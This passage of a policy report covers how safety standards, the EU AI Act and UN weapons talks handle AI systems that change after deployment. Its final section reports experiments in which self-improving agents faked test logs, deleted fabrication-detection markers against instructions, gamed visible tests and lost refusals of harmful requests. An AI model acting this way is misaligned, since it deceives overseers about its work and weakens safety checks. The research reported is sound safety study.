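Machine builders have numerical limits for safety functions in standards older than the regulation. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls and has five performance levels, from a to e. Both express their levels as a rate of dangerous failures, such as failing to stop the robot arm when someone approaches. For safety functions in frequent or continuous use, the levels correspond as follows.

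| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

The strictest band ends at the one in a billion that aviation authorities expect for catastrophic failures. As with aircraft hardware, engineers work these rates out from those of the components. Suppose a relay fails dangerously at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and the arm has two relays, either of which can stop it. A technician tests both every *T* hours. Each relay has a chance of about λ*T* of failing between tests, so the chance that both fail is about (λ*T*)². Dividing by *T* gives the rate per hour:

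λ²*T*

With monthly tests (*T* = 730), this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a single cause, such as overheating, can disable both relays. If such shared causes account for 2% of failures, they add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, far more than the chance of two separate failures. The pair would still reach level e.

This calculation works for random hardware faults because different relays usually wear out at different times. But a design error affects every copy. If two computers run the same faulty program on the same image, both will overlook the same person, so the second adds no protection. The standards therefore handle design errors as DO-178C does, by requiring stricter development methods at higher levels instead of a calculated rate.

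Like design errors, a trained network's mistakes do not come from wear, and they recur whenever a similar image does. An arm's hardware can satisfy level d while its camera model misses people far more often than that level would allow. If someone approaches once a minute and the model misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss about six in every thousand hours. That rate is 6,000 times the upper limit for level d, although not every miss would lead to a collision.

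By the rule of three, showing through operation that a system has no more than one miss per million hours would take three million hours without a miss. A thousand arms running day and night could do this in about four months if they all used the same frozen model. If each arm learned from its own packing station, each would have a different model and would need its own three million hours, or about 340 years.

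In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it as it could with a standard.

### Robots whose bodies also change

Nguyen and colleagues surveyed research on humanoid robots that could keep improving for years after delivery. They describe such a robot by its control policy, perception, memory, workflow and body, all of which may change. In their framework, the robot acts with these parts fixed for hours to months, then updates them from its experience. Each proposed update must pass a safety check before the robot adopts it.

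This separation would give an assessor an identifiable version to test between updates. Nguyen and colleagues also find that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules and leave the main model unchanged. That would make it easier to meet the regulation's requirement that a machine can be corrected at any time. However, people are gradually being replaced as checkers by world models, programs that predict what the robot's actions would do. Like the underwater vehicle's model in ENTRUST, a world model can approve an unsafe update if it leaves out the relevant hazard.

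The survey identifies two major gaps in existing safeguards. First, current systems do not explicitly ensure that an update preserves every safety-critical ability. The packing arm might learn to handle a new type of box but become worse at recognising a crouching person. Second, the safeguards mostly do not cover changes to the machine's body. If a technician fits a heavier gripper, the arm will take longer to stop, so distances that were safe with the old gripper may be too short.

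The first gap makes the ban on hazardous learned changes difficult to satisfy. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could cite the survey as evidence that complete prevention isn't yet feasible, and the notified body would then have to decide whether the manufacturer has come close enough.

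Nguyen and colleagues propose measurements that could inform that decision. The safety-regression rate would track losses of safety over a series of updates. The others cover how quickly a robot adapts, how much it forgets and what the transition costs. They found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids, so manufacturers have no common test to compare their robots on these measures.

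## The EU AI Act and the line between planned and substantial change

The AI Act lets companies describe in advance how a system will change, much as the FDA's change plans do. A change that stays within the description needs no new assessment. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is a company that develops or commissions a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include the AI in many medical devices, and AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

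### Learning systems and feedback loops

Under Article 3, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition covers systems whether or not they learn after deployment, so a provider can't avoid the Act by freezing its model. Some later provisions apply only to systems that continue to learn in use.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. If such a system keeps learning, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

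A bank's lending model learns from borrowers who repaid or defaulted, but rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Suppose the model estimates that 20% of applicants who recently changed jobs would default, when the true figure is 10%, and the bank rejects them all. Retraining can't correct the error, because without loans these applicants produce no repayment data.

The bank could lend to a small random sample of them anyway. If it turns down 4,000 such applicants a month and lends to 1%, it makes 40 test loans. With a true default rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error on one month's loans is about 9 percentage points, barely enough to rule out 20%. After a year and 480 loans, the margin is under 3 points. But borrowers may take a year or more to default, so a model retrained monthly could go through a dozen versions before the first results are complete. Article 15 doesn't specify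 how large such a sample should be or how much bias may remain.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a similar loop in another part of the lending process. A program flagged borrowers with suspicious owners. Reviewers checked every flag but only 5% of the cases it cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. When the rule for flagging became narrower, the program edited its own settings to adapt. In one version, it accepted any edit that reduced the errors reviewers could see. After one of the rule changes, the share of suspicious cases it missed rose from 1.8% to an average of 79.7%, because it had largely stopped flagging. In another version, each edit also had to preserve nearly all the correct answers on past cases, relabelled under the new rule, and the share stayed at 1.8%.

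The program was a simple set of rules with some random errors, all the data were synthetic, and the 5% figure was an assumption. The simulation still shows why a provider needs to check the outcomes that a learning system doesn't normally receive.

### What counts as substantial

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

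The recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which may not include a model that staff retrain by hand. The distinction has little effect here because the definition of a substantial modification excludes all planned changes.

The AI Act defines substantial change more broadly than the machinery regulation does, because a change can be substantial under the Act even if it only affects a system's decisions and requires no new protective equipment.

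### A credit model that retrains every month

Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring model for its own use. Its documentation states that the model will retrain each month on the last three years of loans, with the same 30 inputs. To measure how well the model ranks applicants, the bank pairs borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid and checks how often the model gave the defaulter the higher risk score. The original model does this in 80% of pairs, and the plan requires each new version to do it in at least 78%. The plan also requires the rejection rates for creditworthy men and creditworthy women to differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

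In the fourteenth month, unemployment rises. Retraining gives more weight to recent missed payments, and the new version gets 79% of pairs right, with a gap of 2 points between men and women. Nobody predicted the new weights, but the bank had planned the retraining and assessed the limits. The change is therefore probably exempt, although the bank now refuses some applicants who would have received a loan a month earlier.

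The bank then adds a thirty-first input, the applicant's spending on groceries and travel. The new version gets 84% of pairs right, but the gap between men and women grows to 5 points. The plan did not include this data, and the change affects whether the model meets the Act's requirements on bias, so the bank would need a new assessment. It might not have to start from scratch. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. (CERRE is a think tank whose work on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

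A new input that raises accuracy from 80% to 80.5% and leaves the gap unchanged is a harder case. The change is still outside the plan, but the Act doesn't specify how large an effect has to be before it affects compliance. The Act also doesn't set the limits inside the plan. The bank chose 78% and 3 points, but another could choose 75% and 5 points if it could defend them as appropriate.

The bank also assesses itself, because Article 43 allows internal assessment for credit scoring, without a notified body. It writes the plan, sets the limits and decides whether a later change exceeds them. An authority may disagree afterwards, whereas the FDA reads a change plan before approving a device. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan would avoid many later assessments, but the bank has to assess the changes as well as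 list them, so it can't simply write that the model will improve. If it has tested only monthly retraining with 30 inputs, it has little evidence about other changes.

Akhtyamov suggests that a self-changing system could meet Article 43(4) if its documentation listed every permitted edit and the rule for accepting one. The simulated program worked this way, rejecting any edit that made more than 0.5% of its previously correct answers wrong. After the most demanding rule change, the program made the right repair in only five of ten runs, because random errors pushed the repair over this limit. With a limit of 1%, it succeeded in all ten. Akhtyamov chose both limits, and no supervisor has reviewed the design. It would also be much harder to list every permitted edit for an agent that writes its own instructions in ordinary language.

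### Changes without an obvious owner

Many changes to AI systems don't involve retraining. CERRE's list of changes that might affect compliance includes new instructions to a model, external tools, different safety filters and weaker human oversight. In one of its examples, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, then uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The employer has changed no code or training data, but different people get interviews. If such an adjustment counts as substantial, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

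The same software may rely on a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which can do many kinds of task. When the vendor replaces that model with a newer one, accuracy may change significantly. Whether the replacement counts as a substantial change depends largely on what the vendor planned for.

Agents are a worse fit for these rules. If a company changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, the Act treats the company as its provider. But an AI office assistant with access to a company's files might start ranking job candidates even though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE notes that the rule does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. An ordinary assistant has also never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved version or documented plan to compare it with.

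### Medical devices

A manufacturer of AI medical devices usually has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's older Medical Device Regulation. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that the two laws treat planned changes differently. Under the device regulation, manufacturers must tell the notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect its safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only an addition to its certificate. The regulation has no exception for changes the manufacturer planned.

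In the United States, an approved plan would cover certain updates to the intensive-care alarm in the FDA's guidance. In Europe, the AI Act might exempt the same updates, but the device regulation would require the manufacturer to report them.

The device regulation also requires software to be repeatable. If this means that the device must always give the same answer to the same input, a device that learns in use can't comply. A more workable reading would treat the model's version as one of the conditions that must stay the same. The manufacturer could then keep a copy of every version and show that each one answers consistently.

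In 2025, the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which issues guidance on the device regulation, published a joint document on how that regulation and the AI Act fit together. They recommend that a predetermined change that is exempt under the AI Act not count as a change under the device regulation's notification rule either. This is a sensible reading if the notified body has already examined the full range of permitted changes, because the device it approved then includes that range. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter, similarly concludes that most device laws appear to allow a device to change within a range that an assessor has examined. In its example, software that detects one form of dementia and learns to detect another would have a new purpose outside that range and would need a new assessment.

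However, the joint guidance is not legally binding. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, doubts that all notified bodies will follow it, since they tend to be strict and the EU's highest court has increased their exposure to liability. A notified body that accepted the exemption could face a claim that it should have assessed the update if a retrained device harmed someone, a risk it avoids by insisting on notification. Manufacturers also have no EU guidance on what a change plan must contain. Hogan Lovells expects future EU guidance to follow that of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

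Even an update that follows the manufacturer's plan exactly can cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another watches for deterioration afterwards. The second system raises alarms more readily for patients the first rates as high-risk. If an update to the first moves some patients into a lower category, the second will wait longer before raising an alarm for them, although nobody has changed it. The update plan covers only the first manufacturer's device.

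### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a numerical threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

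For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation *C* as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. The Commission's examples include an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A company that further trains the whole model leaves *P* unchanged, so it exceeds the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original training used.

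| Change to the model | Training tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 100% |
| The threshold | 6 trillion | 5.5 × 10²² | 33% |
| Training on 100 million more tokens | 100 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0006% |
| Training on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000003% |
| New instructions, memory or tools | none | none | 0% |

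A hundred million tokens is about 750 novels' worth of text, but the company could train on 60,000 times that much before reaching the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that knows this has a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, six times the fixed one.

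The guidelines don't say how to treat a series of modifications. If a company trains a model further every month, each time using 3% of the original computation, no single step comes near the threshold, but the total after a year is 36%, which exceeds it. Whether the company has become a provider depends on whether the steps count together.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider could double the amount of training without legally creating a new model. It still has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

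### Whether computation measures change

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability, but gives reasonable arguments for using it. Companies can estimate computation fairly easily. A relative threshold also applies evenly to large and small models, because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more computation.

The rule works best for the paperwork required of providers. A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model and becomes its provider has to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company that trained on a thousand examples has little to summarise, so exempting it does not do much harm.

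The argument is weaker for systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, but the provider may not foresee the effect of one below it either. Training on a thousand examples can be enough to change how readily a model refuses dangerous requests, and new tools can let it act on its own without any training. Akhtyamov's program began missing most suspicious cases after edits that involved no training. The program contained no language model, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. However, researchers have also seen AI agents become less safe as they changed their own memory and tools.

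The amount of computation used can also overstate how much a model has changed. A company could train a model on six trillion more tokens of text much like the original data and get one that behaves almost the same. The rule measures the computation used for a modification, but a safety threshold would need to measure the modification's effect, for example by running the same tests before and after.

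If a bank builds a lightly modified model into its credit-scoring system, the rules on high-risk systems apply, however little computation the bank used for the modification. The Act has no comparable rule for changes to general-purpose assistants and agents that are not high-risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act definitively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original computation. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

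### Later deadlines and missing guidance

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The 2026 amendment that moved machinery to its own regime also postponed them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they were postponed because harmonised standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

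Companies also lack official guidance on substantial modifications. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies that adopted the Act early complains that the definition is vague. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. It recommends lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, like the existing ones for medical software, and numerical thresholds where feasible. A single number for every high-risk system would be even harder to justify than one for all medical software. The guidelines could instead require each provider to state its own limits in advance and compare every version with the one it originally assessed.

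The postponement makes the definition more important. A system in use on the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and a recital in the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Suppose the bank puts its credit model into service in November 2027 and retrains it every month. The definition compares each change with what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, but this model never had one. If monthly retraining doesn't count as a significant change, the model could keep learning for years without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

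## Weapons that learn in use

The AI Act exempts systems made solely for military use. States discuss AI in weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, militaries already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. China has proposed banning some autonomous weapons, and one of the characteristics it would ban is the ability to change through learning.

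### China's "evolution" criterion

In 2018 China gave the talks a list of five characteristics that define a lethal autonomous weapon. It used nearly the same list in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), but this time to define "unacceptable" weapons:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
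- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It evolves.

A weapon evolves if, by interacting with its environment, it can "learn autonomously, expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". The 2018 wording, which Lawfare quotes, has "in a way" instead of "in a degree". Both versions describe a self-evolving system as this report defines it, but add the condition that the results surprise people.

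China suggested banning weapons that have all five characteristics, following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It also encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution, but the paper doesn't propose any.

### Whether the definition is too narrow

A hypothetical drone bombs mobile radars, returns to base and keeps learning from its attacks. After some months, it has unexpectedly learned to recognise a radar truck by its raised mast, before the radar is switched on. It then starts to bomb television vans, which also have masts.

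The drone is lethal, acts alone and has evolved in China's sense of the word. But its operators can call it back, and it chooses between targets, though badly. It therefore lacks two of the five required characteristics, and the proposed ban would not cover it.

Lawfare objected that a ban under the 2018 version might be little more than symbolic, and might implicitly legitimise any weapon with a shutdown switch or some ability to tell targets apart. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes the threshold as extremely high. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, Canada was concerned that the emphasis on lethality could leave states free to build non-lethal autonomous weapons.

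The fourth characteristic causes the most trouble because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. A weapon with the four characteristics other than evolution would therefore be illegal whether or not it learned, so the evolution criterion would never affect the outcome.

The Chinese delegates interviewed for the forum post did not consider the definition narrow, because they expected rapid technical progress to make weapons with no human role possible soon. The 2022 paper also partly answers the charge of legitimising everything else by saying that "acceptable" weapons must always remain under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time, and comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. The drone that bombs television vans would probably fail this test, so it would be neither unacceptable nor acceptable.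 China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. The paper also says that its list of five characteristics is incomplete, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, a longer list would make the ban even narrower.

### Legal reviews of a weapon that keeps learning

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states that have joined it to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol.

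Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell need to know its accuracy and blast radius, which are much the same for every shell of that type. For the drone, they also need to know how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar. Suppose testers show it 3,000 civilian vehicles and it attacks none. By the rule of three, they can claim with 95% confidence that it would attack no more than 0.1% of similar vehicles. Once the drone has learned about masts, that figure applies only to the earlier version.

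The argument that learning invalidates a weapon's legal review holds for the findings about targeting, which matter most for an autonomous weapon. The review's findings about the bomb itself would still be valid.

Reviews of ordinary weapons also go out of date. If the fighting moves from a desert to a city, even a drone that doesn't learn in use will meet vehicles that the testers never showed it. But commanders know when the fighting has moved and can restrict the drone's use or ask for new tests, whereas they may not know what a learning drone has learned.

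Combat also provides poor training data. The drone can detect that a truck is burning, but not whether it carried a radar or a television crew, so it may count either strike as a success. The bank's lending model had a similar problem, because it had no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Unlike those applicants, who were not trying to mislead the model, an enemy could use decoys to mistrain the drone.

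### Freezing the weapon or repeating the review

The simplest remedy is to switch off learning before the drone leaves base. Staff could still collect its recordings, train a new version and send it for review. This would keep the review accurate but slow adaptation. If testers can stage 100 encounters a day, showing each new version 3,000 civilian vehicles takes a month, and the enemy may have changed its equipment by then. China's paper names adaptability to complex surroundings as one of the main purposes of autonomy, so some armed forces would be reluctant to accept this delay.

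A second remedy is to let the weapon change but repeat the review after certain changes. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), takes this approach. Under the draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The draft doesn't specify who has to make the modification, so the rule could cover changes that a weapon makes to itself by learning.

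However, someone has to test the weapon to find out whether a change has a significant impact, and testing is much of the work of a review. The draft also doesn't say whether to compare the weapon with the version that lawyers last reviewed or with its most recent version. The rule says only that states "should" carry out these reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted this part of the draft to become the basis for legal rules, and pointed out that weapons reviews are already a legal duty under Article 36.

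US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires renewed testing after changes to a system. It binds the department's staff, which makes it firmer than the UN draft, but the department can rewrite it without asking other countries. Testing is also separate from legal review. A test might show that the drone now attacks one civilian vehicle in 500, and lawyers would then have to judge whether anyone may lawfully use it. Both rules work best when engineers install an update on a known date. If the drone changes a little on every flight, someone has to decide when it has changed enough for the rules to apply.

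### Limiting what the weapon may learn

The draft's third remedy is for states to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". It mentions real-time machine learning as one way a system might make such changes.

The clause does not define "mission parameters". Under a neighbouring clause, states are to restrict the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area and the number of attacks, so the term probably refers to these limits. Engineers can enforce most of them with fixed software outside the learning system. For example, a clock can end a drone's mission after two hours, and a counter can end it after four attacks.

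The type of target is harder to keep fixed. The drone's orders may specify "radar vehicles" throughout the war, but the vehicles it recognises as radars change every week, so it bombs different things without modifying its orders. The packing arm's learning camera had the same weakness.

Another clause in the draft comes closer to solving this by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This resembles China's phrase about exceeding human expectations, but here unpredictability alone is enough to prohibit a weapon's use. The drone would be illegal to use once its operators could no longer anticipate what it would bomb, even if they could still call it back. The draft sets no figure for how predictable a weapon has to be.

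In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a later draft, the ICRC described this clause as essential. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of a risky target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Learning could make that risk worse, because a weapon that had learned from the first bus might attack others like it. The ICRC's limit would rule out buses as targets, although the weapon would still have to recognise one.

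### The UN talks in 2026

The group of experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. At the start of the group's last session, its draft still contained strong language on learning. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft called for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. It also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

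The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, stating that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development had been removed. This is a particular loss for weapons that learn, because traceability, for instance, would help investigators find out when the drone began to associate masts with radars.

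Some version of the rule on mission parameters seems to have survived. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said a few hours before the adoption that, in its reading, paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. On this reading, the drone could still learn to fly better routes. Turkey added that the text creates no new legal obligations.

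The report then went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

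Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. A binding limit on what weapons may learn is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028, although existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons.

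### Whether outsiders could verify a ban

The protocol on blinding lasers, which China uses as its model, has no inspection system. An inspector who got hold of a laser could at least measure its power, but a drone that learns in use can look exactly like one that doesn't, and may contain the same parts.

Watching the weapon in battle would not prove whether it had learned its behaviour either. If it bombs a television van, it may have learned to do so, but it may also have had wrong coordinates, a faulty update from its engineers or an order from a human.

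Inspectors would need access to the drone's software. They could then compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the stored program or its weights change. If the fingerprint is the same before and after a mission, the stored model has not changed. Otherwise, inspectors need the maintenance records to tell whether the drone learned or staff installed a new version. They also need to recover the drone, which they can't do with the many attack drones that explode with their targets.

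States show little sign of allowing this. In the September talks, Turkey said nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The December 2025 draft encourages states to exchange legal review practices, but only voluntarily.

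Even with full access, inspectors could not easily apply China's wording, because they would have to establish what people had expected of the weapon. A government could write in its files that the drone "will learn to recognise new kinds of radar vehicle", and then claim that it had expected the drone to learn what it did about masts. Companies have a similar incentive under the AI Act to describe planned changes broadly, but an authority can at least challenge their descriptions.

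Outsiders therefore cannot verify a ban on evolution in China's sense. If owners cooperated, outsiders could check drones that return against a narrower rule, that a weapon's software must stay the same from take-off to landing. Verifying the proposed bans on AI that improves itself without approval would also require access to the developer's systems.

States might follow such a rule even without inspections. Their own military lawyers would apply it, and commanders have good reason to distrust a drone that might learn to bomb their own trucks. That reason is weakest when the enemy changes its decoys every week and a drone that can't learn keeps missing. A government would then gain most from breaking the rule, and other governments would have little chance of finding out.

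## Measured loss of safety in self-evolving AI agents

Researchers can examine AI agents much more freely than weapons. They can copy an agent, let the copy change itself, and give both versions the same safety tests. In several such experiments since 2025, agents that had practised only harmless tasks carried out harmful requests more often than before.

### What an agent can change in itself

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which acts on the model's output by running commands or clicking buttons, for example. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts that an agent might change:

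- The model's weights, by training on new examples.
- Its memory, a store of notes on earlier tasks. The program looks up relevant notes and adds them to the model's instructions.
- Its tools, small programs that the agent writes or downloads and can use again.
- Its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, such as drafting three answers and choosing one.

Many companies build agents on a model that another company hosts, so they have no access to the weights. Their agents can still change the other three parts. Shao and colleagues tested all four and introduced the word "misevolution" for harm that arises from an agent's self-improvement.

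### An agent that rewrites its own program

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program while the model inside it stays fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming problems.

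The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 problems, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and a further 140 if its score is among the best. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, as two ancestors of the best agent did.

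After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view and edit parts of files, and to try several solutions before choosing one. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent also outscored the original, by 59.5% to 19%. A run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, according to The Decoder.

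Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. But Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, describes how the system cheated. An agent wrote a fake log of its code passing tests that it had never run. It later read the log and treated the tests as passed.

The researchers then rewarded the system for reducing such fabrications. It often found real solutions, but it sometimes removed the markers the researchers used to detect fabrications, despite an instruction to leave them alone. One version got a perfect score this way. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change to the code.

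The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, but they could interfere with the evidence used to score them. An assessor who saw only the perfect score would have concluded that the problem was solved. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes similar behaviour on a larger scale. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms, agents improved their score on the tests they could see without improving on the real task.

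Even a coding score obtained without cheating may be a poor measure of how well an agent can improve itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which develops a successor to the system, finds a mismatch between the two and instead judges an agent by its descendants' scores.

### Losing refusals through self-training

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had written their own programming exercises, solved them and trained on the results. A Python interpreter checked the answers. One safety test, RedCode-Gen, consists of 160 requests for malicious code. A coding model with 7 billion parameters refused 50 of the requests (31.3%) before self-training and one (0.6%) afterwards. A model twice the size refused 32.5% before and 5% afterwards.

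On HarmBench, a set of 400 varied harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 8 percentage points in the four models tested, even though their exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

These models were small, and the coding models already complied with most malicious requests at the start. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) covers models that began with much better safety training. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training they refused about 70% to 75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

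Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. It had trained on exercises from a separate program, which made them harder as the agent improved. The agent's rate of unsafe completions on a selection of 140 test cases rose from 39.5% before this training to 55.3% after it. The change varied across the ten categories. For phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while for CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated users) it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each category had about 14 cases, so the overall figure is more reliable than the category figures.

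### Losing caution through memory

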